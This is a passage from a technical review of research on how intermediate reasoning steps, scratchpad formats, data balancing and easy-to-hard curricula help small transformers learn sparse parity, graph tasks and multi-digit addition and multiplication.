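Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, gave the first proof that intermediate steps can make an otherwise unlearnable task learnable. Their hidden subset contained half of the input bits, and they appended the tree of pairwise products to the input. A simple recurrent network then reaches any desired error rate in polynomially many updates, while training on answers alone needs exponentially many. The polynomial result assumes a very wide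 network in which only the recurrent weights change. The exponential result applies to full gradient descent, but stochastic gradient descent, which uses small random batches, can learn parities efficiently from specially constructed starting weights.

Wies and colleagues show that when the network relies on its own earlier steps, the final error rate is at most the sum of the error rates of the individual steps. If each of 127 steps has an error rate of 0.1%, the answer is wrong in at most 12.7% of cases. They also extend the positive result to every function computable in polynomial time, provided the training data give the value of every gate in a circuit that computes the function.

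The experiments used a transformer the size of BERT-base, an early language model, on inputs of 8 to 256 bits. At 32 bits, the network learned the task easily with the intermediate products, but without them it had learned nothing after more than two million training steps.

Kim and Suzuki proved that their one-layer transformer can learn the parity in a single gradient update when training supplies the correct earlier steps and somewhat more than n² examples. Attention in this model depends only on position, the function φ is fixed, and k is a power of two.

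They also studied training in which the network must build on its own earlier steps. Errors then grow along the chain and hide the signal. To prevent this, they let each step read only lower levels of the tree, round the weights to whole numbers after every update, and add random strings without labels. A step whose output is almost constant on those strings is still untrained, so a filter blanks everything that depends on it. With these changes, learning takes log₂ k updates.

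Kim and Suzuki compared four ways of training a network on 64-bit inputs. The network learned nothing when trained only on answers, even with extra layers. When it trained on the steps but had to use its own earlier outputs, many steps improved, but the final answer stayed at chance because the top of the tree is uninformative until every level below it is right. The network solved the task when it was given the correct earlier steps, and also when the filter was used.

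The steps should also come in a consistent order. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) describes a transformer trained on 100-bit inputs with 50, 75 or 90 hidden bits. When the steps multiplied the hidden bits in the same order in every example, the number of examples needed for 95% accuracy hardly depended on k, the number of hidden bits. When each example used its own random order, the number of examples needed grew almost in proportion to k, though learning was still easier than with no steps.

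### Removing the steps one level at a time

Written steps make the answer slower to produce. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, proved that a network can learn from the steps and then do without them. Earlier curricula for implicit chain of thought removed steps one by one. Theirs, called Log-ICoT, removes a whole level of the tree at a time, so it needs only log₂ k stages. With 16 hidden bits there are 15 products and four stages:

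| Stage | Products still in the training data | Products replaced by blanks | What the next layer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0 | 8 products of two hidden bits |
| 2 | 7 | 8 | 4 products of four |
| 3 | 3 | 12 | 2 products of eight |
| 4 | 1, the answer | 14 | the product of all 16 |

Blanks keep the sequence the same length, so every removed product still has a position where the network can compute it in its hidden states. After stage 1, the first layer computes the eight pairwise products. The second layer combines these in stage 2, and so on up the tree. At the end, the network computes the answer from the input bits in one pass.

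The theorem covers a transformer with log₂ k layers and k proportional to n. Each stage takes one gradient step on a fresh batch of somewhat more than n² examples. With high probability, the final error is then exponentially small. The proof depends on several simplifications:

- The fixed function φ replaces the trainable MLP, and only the attention weights learn.
- Gates, which decide at each position whether a layer writes a new value or passes on the old one, follow the levels of the tree. With ordinary residual connections, nearly constant values would spread through the later layers and hide the signal.
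- A special attention mask lets each step read only lower levels.
- Rounding the attention weights to whole numbers after each update keeps finished layers from changing.
- The designer knows the shape of the tree, although the network must still find out which input bits belong in it.

These choices also mean that the layer being trained can read only the input bits and the levels below its own, which are blank by then. The products still visible therefore serve only as targets, and the method is close to using an auxiliary loss to train each layer in turn to hold one level of the tree. An ordinary transformer could also read the visible steps, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

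Huang and colleagues tested the method on 30 bits with 16 hidden ones. They used the same simplified architecture, with four layers, and trained it for 500 steps per stage. The error jumped each time a level disappeared, then quickly fell back to almost zero. The final network got every validation example right, and each layer's attention settled on exactly the two values needed for each product. Training used at most about a million strings, a thousandth of all possible 30-bit inputs, so memorisation can't explain the result.

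The trained network is a computational shortcut that uses four layers in place of 15 written steps. It doesn't have the weakness of the counting shortcut, because each product has only four input combinations and random strings contain all of them equally often. It should therefore handle strings with unusually many ones, although the experiment used only uniformly random bits. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that tasks without such a tree would need another way to divide the steps into stages.

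Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, proved a similar result for a one-layer transformer with a simplified form of attention, removing the steps one at a time. Their state-tracking experiments with a more standard transformer were less encouraging. They trained networks to follow machines such as wrap-around counters, first with all the states written out and then with the states gradually removed. The more states they removed, the worse the networks did on inputs with unusually high or low totals. At a fixed number of parameters, wide networks also learned to skip the steps more reliably than deep ones, which doesn't fit the idea that each written step moves into its own layer.

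### Starting with unbalanced inputs

A curriculum can also help when the training data contains no intermediate steps. In *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023) first trained networks on strings made up almost entirely of +1s, then on the whole dataset.

In a string with a single −1, the label is −1 if that bit is in the hidden set and +1 otherwise, so one such example shows whether that bit is in the set. If each of 100 bits is −1 with probability 1%, about 37% of strings have exactly one −1.

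The same effect appears in the averages. Let μ be the average value of each bit, with all bits independent. The covariance between the label and a hidden bit is then

μ^(k−1) − μ^(k+1),

while for any other bit it is zero. For balanced bits μ is 0, so with more than one hidden bit both covariances vanish. With five hidden bits and μ = 0.98, the covariance for a hidden bit is about 0.037, large enough for gradient descent to pick out.

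The positive theorem applies to a two-layer fully connected network when the number of hidden bits is fixed. The first layer trains on the unbalanced strings and learns large weights for the hidden bits and nearly zero weights for the rest. The second layer then trains on all the data and learns which label goes with each total of the hidden bits. Training takes about n steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. The network learns a form of counting, which is safe here because every possible count of a few hidden bits appears reasonably often in random strings.

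The matching negative theorem covers fully connected networks of similar size trained with noisy gradients and without the curriculum. These networks need more training steps if at least six bits are hidden and unbalanced strings make up less than about 1/n³ of the data, or one in a million for 100-bit strings. A developer would need a huge dataset to collect enough unbalanced strings at that rate. The gap in training steps is polynomial, far smaller than the exponential gap for written steps.

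In experiments, the curriculum helped under milder conditions. With 100 bits, five of them hidden, an ordinary fully connected network trained with the curriculum needed about the same number of steps whatever the share of unbalanced strings. Without the curriculum, it needed more steps as unbalanced strings became rarer. The curriculum did harm when half the strings were unbalanced, and saved the most data when only 1% were. A six-layer transformer with seven hidden bits also benefited, but less.

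### The globality barrier

These results leave open which other tasks are hard to learn from answers alone. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) proposed a measure called the globality degree. It is the smallest number of input tokens that, together with the number of times each token occurs in the input, carry non-negligible information about the answer. "Non-negligible" means the information shrinks no faster than polynomially as the input gets longer.

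If the hidden set contains k bits, and k is at most half the total, the globality degree is k, because any k − 1 bits give no information about the parity. Parity over all bits is different because the token counts determine the answer. This fits the tendency of transformers to learn that task by counting.

Their main example is a graph task in which the input lists the edges of either one cycle of 2n nodes or two cycles of n nodes, and the model must decide whether two given nodes are connected. If they are, they lie n edges apart. Any n − 1 edges look the same in both cases, so the globality degree is at least n. A transformer with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task within 100,000 iterations once n reached 7. Mixing in smaller cycles, a curriculum of sorts, lowered the globality degree, and the network began to learn the n = 7 case within 30,000 iterations.

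Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a standard transformer starting from random weights can efficiently learn to do better than chance if and only if the globality degree stays constant as inputs grow. They proved the "only if" direction for one variant of the cycle task, under technical assumptions about the network and its training. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) still describes the general claim as a conjecture.

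A scratchpad adds memory and computation, but it doesn't remove the barrier if the training signal covers only the final answer. The network can write anything on such a free scratchpad, but its early notes have no useful relation to the answer, so the gradient doesn't favour one note over another. Abbe and colleagues extended their proof to the free scratchpad for the same variant of the cycle task. The proof applies to networks trained from scratch, not to language models that have already learned to write useful steps.

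Specifying the contents of the scratchpad does remove the barrier. For parity, each written step can be the product of the hidden bits so far, which depends on only two earlier tokens. With these steps, a transformer learned the parity of the first 200 bits of a 400-bit string.

### A scratchpad that shows only the last state

A network that has learned to compute step by step may still fail on problems that need more steps than it saw in training. Abbe and colleagues trained a transformer on graphs with 24 nodes and had it write out the path from the starting node. The path always had six steps in training and twelve in the test, while the number of nodes and edges stayed the same. The network was perfect on the training distribution but failed the test. Each new step could draw on all the earlier ones, and the network had fitted the number of steps it saw in training.

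Their inductive scratchpad prevents this by letting the network see only the question and the latest state. In the notation they use,

s[i] = g(Q, s[i−1]),

where Q is the question, s[i] the state after step i, and g the rule that the network has to learn. An attention mask hides all earlier states, and the positions restart so that the latest state always comes directly after the question. Every step in training is then an example of the same rule at the same positions, whether it is the second or the twentieth. With this change, the network could follow longer paths than it had seen. The recency bias that Liu and colleagues added to their parity scratchpad served a similar purpose, but it only favoured the latest state, while the mask removes the alternatives.

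For parity over all bits, Abbe and colleagues scattered the input over 60 slots with blanks in between. Each state recorded the current bit's position and value and the parity so far. After training on up to 30 bits, the network did well on 50, and on 55 with some random seeds. In their rough comparison, an earlier method that put a label in front of every bit generalized from 30 bits to 50. The gain in length is therefore modest, but their method doesn't need the labels.

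They tried two formats for addition. In the first, they scattered the digits among blanks, as in the parity task, and the network wrote the positions of the two digits it was about to add. Trained on numbers of up to 10 digits, the network reached 18 digits, or 20 with some seeds. In the second, they put random characters in front of each number and rotated both numbers by one place after each step, so that the next two digits to add were always in the same positions. With this format, the network generalized from 4 digits to 26, or 30 with some seeds.

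These formats make the task easier. The blanks let short training inputs cover all the positions that longer ones use, and the rotation means the network doesn't have to find the next digits. Abbe and colleagues say they could not avoid such formatting with absolute positions in the input. The fixed number of slots also limits inputs to 60 bits for parity and 30 digits for addition.

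## Addition: varying operands, carries and positions in the training data

Column addition also keeps a running state, a single carry bit that each column updates, working from right to left. A pair of digits that sums to 8 or less produces a carry of 0, and a pair that sums to 10 or more produces a carry of 1, whatever carry came in. A pair that sums to 9 passes on the carry it receives. The carry therefore works like the memory cell in Liu and colleagues' flip-flop experiments. Most columns write a new value, while a column whose digits sum to 9 acts as an "ignore" instruction.

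### Why random sums teach carrying badly

Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 45 sum to 8 or less, 45 to 10 or more, and 10 to exactly 9. A column in a random sum therefore has a 1/10 chance of summing to 9 and passing along any carry it receives, and a run of five such columns starting at a given position occurs about once in 100,000 examples. In about half of those cases, no carry arrives from the right and the correct digits are all 9s. A training set of 10,000 random sums will probably contain no carry that travels through five columns at that position.

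Training minimises the average error, so it gives very little weight to long carry chains, which are rare. A network that decides on a carry by checking only the next column to the right is wrong about 5% of the time. Checking two columns reduces this to about 0.5%, and each further column removes about nine-tenths of the remaining errors, so the gain from learning the complete rule shrinks quickly.

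Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, found a network that had stopped at two columns. It had one layer and three attention heads, and they trained it on about 1.8 million five-digit sums. If s_i is the sum of the two digits in column i, counting from the right, its rule for each answer digit is

digit_i = (s_i + c_i) mod 10,

c_i = 1 if s_(i−1) ≥ 10, or if s_(i−1) = 9 and s_(i−2) ≥ 10; otherwise c_i = 0.

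The rule uses the column itself and its two neighbours to the right. For 44,445 + 55,555, it gives the wrong answer:

| | Hundred-thousands | Ten-thousands | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | | 4 + 5 | 4 + 5 | 4 + 5 | 4 + 5 | 5 + 5 |
| Column sum | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Correct answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three-column rule | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

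The tens and hundreds digits are correct because the carry starts in the units column, at most two places away. For the thousands digit, the rule uses only the hundreds and tens, which are both 9s, so it adds no carry and the result is 99,000 instead of 100,000. But the rule fails on only about 1.35% of random five-digit sums, so an ordinary test would make the network look nearly perfect.

### Writing the units first

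A transformer that writes its answer from left to right has to start with the leading digit, which can depend on every digit of both numbers. People avoid this problem by starting with the units. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested whether a different format makes addition easier to learn. They trained a network with 10.6 million parameters from scratch on sums of numbers with up to three digits.

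In the plain format, a training example reads 128+367=495. The reversed format writes the answer backwards, as 594. A simplified scratchpad also shows the digit and the carry for each column, and a detailed scratchpad shows the whole procedure, including which digits are left to add.

| Format | Examples needed for perfect accuracy | Tokens per example |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | not reached; about 87% with 10,000 | 13 |
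| Reversed | about 2,500 in one comparison, over 4,000 in another | 15 |
| Simplified scratchpad | 2,000 | 64 |
| Detailed scratchpad | 1,000 | 281 |

More detailed formats needed fewer training examples but not fewer tokens. The reversed format needed about 60,000 tokens even with 4,000 examples, compared with 128,000 for the simplified scratchpad and 281,000 for the detailed one.

Writing the answer in reverse, units first, helps because each digit then depends only on its own column and one carry. The network can work out that carry from the previous pair of digits and the answer digit just written, however far the carry has travelled. If the previous pair sums to 9, an answer digit of 0 means that a carry came in and passes to the next column, while a 9 means that there is no carry. So 44,445 + 55,555, in which every column produces a carry, needs no more information per step than any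 other sum.

One test by Lee and colleagues suggests that the network learned to add column by column. They replaced the first two digits of its answer with random wrong ones and let it write the third. In the reversed format, the third digit was never more than 1 away from the correct value and was exactly right 81% of the time, so the earlier digits could apparently affect only the carry. In the plain format, the same change reduced exact accuracy to 50%.

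This skill depended partly on where digits appeared in the training examples. When no training example had a 5 in the units place, the reversed-format network correctly answered only 66% of sums with a 5 there, although it had seen 5s in the other columns. A network that used one addition table for every column would not have made these errors. The skill also did not transfer to other lengths, and a network trained on one- and three-digit sums in the reversed format could not add two-digit numbers.

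The detailed scratchpad didn't help the network add longer numbers either. After training on numbers of up to three digits, the network was given 8465 + 3541, copied the numbers as 846 and 351, and added those. Reversing the digits and writing out the steps made the carry procedure much easier to learn, but only at the lengths in the training data.

A correct answer after written steps also doesn't prove that the network used those steps. Lee and colleagues replaced the digits and carries in the simplified scratchpad with random ones but kept the final answers correct. The network needed more examples but still reached full accuracy.

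A new format can also conflict with earlier training. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 model on 1,000 examples per task. Reversing the digits raised its accuracy on addition from 34% to 81% but lowered it on subtraction from 85% to 66%. They suggest that the model first had to unlearn the usual way of writing numbers.

They also changed the mix of sums in the training data. Among random sums of two numbers below 1,000, only about one in 10,000 adds two one-digit numbers. The balanced set of 10,000 examples included all 100 one-digit sums, 900 two-digit sums and 9,000 three-digit sums, with about 2,500 examples each for zero, one, two and three carries. Balancing improved accuracy on every test, and the network trained on random samples did poorly even on two-digit sums.

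However, balancing the number of carries adds few examples of a carry that passes through several columns. The sum 555 + 555 has three carries, but each column produces its own, whereas in 445 + 555 a single carry starts in the units and passes through two columns whose digits add up to 9. If the examples in each group are otherwise random, about 80 of the 2,500 sums with three carries are like 445 + 555, compared with about 45 in 10,000 unbalanced sums. The balanced set mainly widened coverage of short numbers and of sums with either no carries or many carries.

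### Adding sums with long carries

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, first trained small networks to find out which sums the networks failed on, then altered 60% of the training data to include more of those sums. For addition, they changed a random selection of digits in one number so that those columns summed to 9. The answers kept the ordinary digit order, with the leading digit first.

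Most of the resulting two-layer networks made no more than three errors per million questions on sums of 5 to 13 digits, though one for 14-digit sums made 199. A million random questions include few very long carries, but Quirke and colleagues report that their models also solve sums such as 5,555,555,555 + 4,444,444,448, where a carry passes through nine columns.

A one-layer network failed on 12,621 of a million five-digit sums, or 1.26%. The three-column rule would fail on a similar share, 1.35%, of random sums.

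The accurate networks used a different rule. It gives each column one of three values: 0 if it can't produce a carry, 1 if it must, and U (uncertain) if its digits sum to 9. It then combines neighbouring columns, with X to the left of Y:

TriAdd(X, Y) = Y if X = U, and X otherwise.

For 44,445 + 55,555, the columns give U, U, U, U, 1. Each U takes the value to its right, so the result is 1, and the network can compute the leading digit before it outputs anything. This works the same way as merging the lift's tables. 0 and 1 are tables that ignore the incoming carry, and U is a table that leaves it unchanged. The network learned a shortcut that is exact for any run of columns that sum to 9, as long as it has room to process the run.

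There is fairly strong evidence that the networks work this way. Quirke and colleagues found the required parts in all 27 accurate networks that could add, some of which could also subtract. In four of these, using activation patching to alter only the deciding carry changed exactly the answer digits that depended on it. In a network that adds five-digit numbers, keeping only the identified components preserved 94% of the original accuracy, while keeping a random set of the same size preserved none. The researchers did not establish that any single attention head selects the column that decides the carry.

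*Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) describes a similar division of labour in a two-layer network for four-digit sums. One head in the second layer brings information about the previous column to the current one. Without this head, every answer was either correct or off by one. Removing the final MLP made the network fail at every position that needed a carry, but adding the missing 1 by hand corrected all of these digits.

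It's less clear how much the extra 9s contributed. According to one appendix of Quirke and colleagues' paper, the added cases lowered the loss. According to another, adding more hard carries was one of the changes that sped up training without lowering the loss, and the smallest design that did lower it had two layers and three heads. Both can be true if the extra cases help only a network deep enough to use them. A comparison of two-layer networks with and without the added 9s would settle this, but the paper doesn't include one.

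The enriched data and the second layer together produced a carry procedure. Quirke and colleagues tested each network only at its training length, so it is unknown whether the procedure would work on longer sums.

### From two-digit to three-digit sums

Column addition has only 200 local cases, because each of the 100 pairs of digits can occur with or without an incoming carry. The 10,000 possible sums of two numbers below 100 include all 200 cases. In *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, Shintani (2026) trained very small transformers on all 10,000 sums and examined why the models still failed on three-digit numbers.

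Holding out random two-digit sums would not have revealed the problem, because a lookup table of the column rules found in 80% of the sums gets all the others right. Shintani instead used a series of tests that each added one difficulty, and fixed each failure with extra training data before looking for the next. The table shows the share of completely correct answers. The first row is for two-digit sums in three-digit layout, and the others are for three-digit sums with a four-digit answer. The starting models differ, so the rows don't form a single series.

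| What went wrong | Data that helped | Comparison model | With the helpful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extra zero in front of each number | The same sums in both layouts | 0.1% | 44.3% |
| The hundreds digit only signalled a carry | Examples aimed at that digit | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Correct leading digits, wrong last digits | Last digits taught together with the correct leading digits | 39.0% | 58.5% |
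| Tens digit too low or too high | Examples aimed at the direction of the error | 66.4% | 82.2% |

The first failure appeared when each number gained a leading zero, although the arithmetic was unchanged. The network answered 92% of sums correctly in the form 49+07=056 but almost none in the form 049+007=0056. Changing the positional encoding made individual digits more accurate, but almost no answers were completely correct. Only training on both layouts helped much, and accuracy on the original layout then fell to 59%. This fix clearly widened the training data's coverage, since the added examples were the same sums in the same layout as the test. The network still correctly answered none of the three-digit sums that had no carry into the hundreds.

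The second failure comes from a statistical shortcut. Two numbers below 100 add up to at most 198, so the hundreds digit in training is always 0 or 1 and always equals the carry from the tens. A network can get it right by copying the carry, without adding two hundreds digits. On 241 + 320, this shortcut gives a hundreds digit of 0 instead of 5.

After training on examples aimed at this error, the network ranked the true digit above the carry value instead of below it, whereas adding the same amount of duplicated old data did not have this effect. With the targeted data, the first two digits were right in 69% of three-digit sums without a carry into the hundreds, compared with almost none before. The complete answer was right in only 3%, because the last digits were now usually wrong.

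For the third failure, Shintani compared several equal-sized sets of extra training examples. Training on the leading digits alone hardly helped, and training on the last digits alone helped somewhat. Training on the last digits together with the correct leading ones helped most, in both a one-layer and a two-layer model. Most of the two-layer model's remaining errors were in the tens digit, which tended to be too low when no carry went into the hundreds and too high when one did. Examples targeting this error also reduced it, and led to better results than the control in nine of ten paired runs on the hardest test.

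The controls show that the content of the extra data mattered as well as its amount. In the second stage, the extra data also removed a specific wrong rule. But the network needed separate repairs for the hundreds, the tens and the combination of both, which would not have been necessary if it had learned the column procedure from the 200 cases. Even after the last repair, it got 18% of the hardest sums wrong. These networks were tiny, with hidden states of 16 or 32 numbers, so larger ones may not fail in the same order.

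### Moving the sum within the text

A model can also get a sum wrong because the sum appears at an unfamiliar position in the input. In *Mitigating Position-Shift Failures in Text-Based Modular Arithmetic*, Yudin (2026) trained two-layer transformers to read two numbers below 97 and give their sum modulo 97. The networks chose the answer from 97 options instead of writing digits, so the experiment tests whether they can find and read the numbers, but not whether they can carry.

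The baseline network was trained with every sum at the start of the text. It was 97% accurate on pairs of numbers that weren't in its training data. In the position test, it scored 99% when the sum was at the start, but 0.7% when filler text moved the same kind of sum eight characters to the right, which is below the roughly 1% that guessing would give.

Yudin tested two packages of changes. The first placed sums at varied positions, starting with characters 10 to 30 and widening the range to 50 and then 70 as training went on. It also showed each sum in four versions and added a consistency loss, which penalised the network for giving them different scores:

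L = L_answer + λ · L_consistency, with λ = 1.

The second package added varied sentences around the sum and special markers at its beginning and end.

| Test | Baseline | First package | Both packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pairs, familiar format | 96.8% | 96.5% | 96.0% |
| Sum at character 0 | 99.0% | 5.7% | 5.0% |
| Sum at character 8 | 0.7% | 8.0% | 22.3% |
| Sum at character 16 | 0.3% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
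| Sum at character 64 | 1.0% | 97.7% | 99.3% |
| Unfamiliar sentences, no markers | 1.2% | 60.3% | 80.5% |

The first package clearly fixed addition at positions 16 to 64. But it combines a wider range, a gradual schedule, four versions of each sum and the consistency loss, so the result doesn't show that the curriculum caused the improvement. The natural comparison would be a network trained on the full range from the start. The further gain on unfamiliar sentences came from the varied sentences, the markers or both. Accuracy rose to 94.5% when the test also included markers, which suggests that they help the network find the sum.

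The limits are clearest at characters 0 and 8, which were both outside the new training range. Accuracy at character 0 fell from 99% to 5%. The network worked at positions within the new range, which was much wider than the old one, but it had not learned that position is irrelevant.

### The order in which networks learn the digits

Reversing the answer was meant to make networks learn addition in the order of carrying, from the units up. In *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues tested this on a harder task, the sum of four numbers below 1,000. They trained a six-layer network on a million examples and tracked the error in each digit. The network learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, tens and units, even when the answer was reversed. It learned faster overall with the plain format, whereas Lee and colleagues had found the reversed format faster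 for two numbers.

The reason is probably similar to why hidden parity is difficult. The units digit of the sum depends on all four units digits, and knowing any three of them gives no information about it. But larger hundreds digits in the input make a larger thousands digit more likely, and training can pick up that correlation immediately.

Once the network has some information about whether a column produces a carry, the answer's digit in that column becomes easier to predict. For example, if the hundreds column produces no carry and one of the hundreds digits being added is 7, the hundreds digit of the answer must be 7, 8 or 9. Zhao and colleagues found that the network's errors in each digit fell at about the time its predictions began to reflect the corresponding correlation.

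They then removed the training signal for the thousands digit, leaving the correct digit in the text. The reversed format puts that digit last, and a person adding by hand wouldn't need it to find the others. Yet after 800,000 training steps, the network got the other three digits wrong about 90% of the time, no better than guessing. For this network, the training signal for the thousands digit acted as a kind of intermediate supervision for the other digits.

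Larger networks with up to 100 million parameters and a pretrained model with about a billion also learned the higher digits first. Two scratchpads that grouped the digits by place value changed how learning progressed, but the models still did not learn the digits in a clean order from the units upwards.

Qiu, Li and colleagues found a different order in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026). Their one-layer network, trained on sums of two five-digit numbers, learned the units digit fastest. The number of addends can't fully explain the difference, because Zhao and colleagues found that the leading digit was also learned first with two numbers. The experiments differ in network depth, number length and training settings, and neither isolates the cause.

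The learning order also doesn't determine the final method. Quirke and colleagues' networks write the leading digit first and still resolve every carry exactly. Zhao and colleagues therefore tested finished networks, trained on reversed answers, with three kinds of unusual sums:

| Test | Two numbers | Three numbers | Four numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible carry in every column | 99.99% | 99.48% | 95.17% |
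| Numbers that differ only in the units | 99.98% | 99.15% | 97.07% |
| Answer within 2 of a multiple of 1,000 | 98.03% | 97.22% | 95.25% |

Learning the digits from the leading one down did little harm here. The largest-carry test is easier than it sounds for two numbers, because in a sum like 999 + 999 every column produces a carry on its own. Answers near a multiple of 1,000 are a better test of carries that pass through 9s, and accuracy with two or three numbers was lowest there. But numbers below 1,000 allow only short runs of 9s.

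The damage was clearer in a separate task, sorting four numbers, where the network learned to compare the digit places at roughly the same time. It sometimes swapped digits between numbers, for instance turning 6589 and 6682 into 6582 and 6689. These errors occurred in 6.6% of cases where the second and last digits implied opposite orders and in 3.6% where they agreed. The overall error rate on ordinary test lists was 1.7%.

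## Easy-to-hard curricula for longer sums, recurrences and long division

Better formats and extra carries made addition easier to learn at the training lengths, but they seldom helped with longer sums. Training in order of difficulty might have three effects. The network might find a solution that it misses when it trains on everything at once, or find the same solution with less training, as hidden-parity networks did when they started on unbalanced strings. It might also solve problems harder than any in the curriculum. These effects are separate, since a network that learns ten-digit addition sooner may still fail at eleven digits.

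### Training on the network's own answers

A network trained on sums of up to 16 digits often gets 17-digit sums right too. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, used this small margin to extend the training data without supplying any more correct answers. Their method is a loop:

1. Train the network on problems with correct answers, up to some difficulty.
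2. Generate slightly harder problems and let the network answer them.
3. For some tasks, discard answers that look wrong.
4. Continue training on the original data and all the self-labelled data, drawing half the examples from the newest set.
5. Go back to step 2 with harder problems.

In symbols, the new data in round r are

D_r = {(x, M_(r−1)(x))},

where x is a new problem and M_(r−1) is the network after the previous round.

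The network was a standard transformer with 14 million parameters and no positional encoding. For addition, it started with 2 million correct sums of 1 to 16 digits, with numbers written units first. Each round added 50,000 sums one digit longer. Without any filtering, the network reached near-perfect accuracy on sums of up to 100 digits. The same method extended string copying and reversal from 10 characters to more than 120.

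The network generalised to problems much longer than any it was given correct answers for. But it labelled each new length itself and then trained on those labels, so it had to extrapolate by only one digit each round. If training on up to 16 digits had taught it a procedure that works for any length, it wouldn't have needed the later rounds.

After each round, Lee and colleagues counted how many further lengths the network could already handle with over 99% accuracy, and this margin grew roughly linearly with training. When they added all of those lengths in each round instead of just the next one, the network reached long sums in far fewer rounds. They chose the lengths by comparing the network's answers with the correct ones, so a developer without correct answers would need another way to judge how far to go. Pretrained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters could take larger steps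 than the small network, and the 3-billion-parameter model did best.

The easy-to-hard order is essential to this method because a network's answers to much harder problems are mostly wrong. Even going directly from five-digit by five-digit multiplication to six-digit by six-digit worked poorly, so Lee and colleagues lengthened one number at a time.

### Keeping wrong answers out

Addition in the ordinary digit order is harder to extend to longer numbers, because the leading digit can depend on every column. A network that started with sums of up to 10 digits got worse after a few unfiltered rounds and then collapsed.

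Wrong answers to longer problems are often too short, because the network drops digits or leaves out written steps. Lee and colleagues therefore discarded any answer that was much shorter than the longest one in its batch. With a margin of two digits, the network stayed above 98% accuracy on sums of up to 70 digits after 60 rounds. The filter checks only length, so it can't detect a wrong digit. It keeps every correct answer unless the network also writes answers that are too long, because correct answers in a batch differ little in length. The sum of two 11-digit numbers, for example, has 11 or 12 digits.

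The other filter is a majority vote. Lee and colleagues trained five networks with different random seeds and kept an answer only if at least four agreed. On five-digit by six-digit multiplication with written steps, the networks were right 31% of the time on average, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were correct. Voting works when the networks make different mistakes, but it can't filter out a mistake that most of them share.

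After seven rounds, accuracy on six-digit by six-digit multiplication was 13.7% without the two filters and nearly perfect with both. After 31 rounds with both filters, the networks could multiply two nine-digit numbers. In a maze task, a vote among three networks did about as well as a program that checked the proposed paths.

Weak filtering fails because errors compound. If a network is 98% accurate at the next length, about 1,000 of 50,000 new examples will be wrong. Training on these errors lowers accuracy at the following length, so the network produces more wrong labels there, an effect Lee and colleagues call an error avalanche. Training on more self-generated answers can lower accuracy further, as it did at 11 and 12 digits for networks that scored below 98% on 11-digit sums.

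To test how much error the loop can tolerate, Lee and colleagues added wrong answers after 5 and after 20 rounds. The network tolerated errors up to a threshold, beyond which its performance collapsed, and the threshold was higher after 20 rounds. Dropped digits and digits that were off by one, the kinds of mistake the network makes itself, did more harm than random numbers of the right length, probably because a network can learn a consistent mistake as a rule. Accuracy on 19-digit sums that the network had mislabelled fell further in later rounds, although the network could still learn longer sums if such examples were rare.

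The loop can't start unless the network already solves some problems at the next difficulty. Multiplication without written steps doesn't meet this condition.

### A few long examples

Another option is to supply correct answers for a few long problems. Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023) call this priming in *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*. Their networks output all the digits of an answer at once. For addition, networks that encoded the distance between tokens instead of their absolute positions could go well past the training length without priming. After training on numbers of up to five digits, the best network in one comparison scored 98.3% on 15-digit sums. No network in that comparison scored above 21.3% on 20-digit sums, though another network in the paper reached 57%.

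Relative positions did not have this effect on multiplication. Networks learned to multiply numbers of up to five digits by numbers of up to three digits almost perfectly, but got every problem wrong when the first number had six digits. When Jelassi and colleagues replaced 50 of the 5,000 first numbers in the training set with 35-digit ones, the network multiplied both five-digit and 35-digit numbers with close to 100% accuracy. Training on short problems first and long ones afterwards required 1,000 long examples, and the network lost the ability to multiply short numbers.

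But the primed network learned only the two ranges of lengths in its data, so it could multiply 35-digit numbers but failed at the lengths in between. When the extra examples had only even lengths, the network learned only even lengths. Priming with 500 examples spread over every length from 6 to 35 gave over 95% accuracy at each length. Building up to 35 digits gradually did not help. Splitting the priming examples among several lengths usually prevented the network from learning 35-digit multiplication, and the only mixture that worked combined 34 and 35 digits.

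With only a few long examples, priming therefore finds a solution that training on short problems misses, but the solution doesn't carry over to lengths without examples. Priming may also need more than 50 long examples. The network went through the 50 long numbers about 1,500 times, and according to the description of the set-up, only those numbers were fixed while the three-digit multipliers were new each time, so it may have seen tens of thousands of correct long products.

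### Borrowing length from a related task

The long examples can come from related tasks. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained networks on sums of up to 16 digits and on related tasks of up to 32 digits. In one experiment, the related tasks were adding each column without carrying and marking which columns receive a carry. For 47 + 38, which equals 85, the correct outputs for these two tasks are 75 and 10 in ordinary digit order.

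Networks trained on addition alone failed just past 16 digits. Training on the related tasks as well let the best runs add numbers of up to about 32 digits, the longest length in those tasks. Accuracy stayed low on longer sums.

The related tasks in this experiment come close to providing intermediate supervision at the longer length. Adding their two outputs column by column always gives the correct sum, so the network had training labels for both parts of a 32-digit answer and only had to combine them. Leaving out either task weakened the effect. But this can't be the whole explanation, because subtraction also helped, as did multiplication by a three-digit number with the steps written out.

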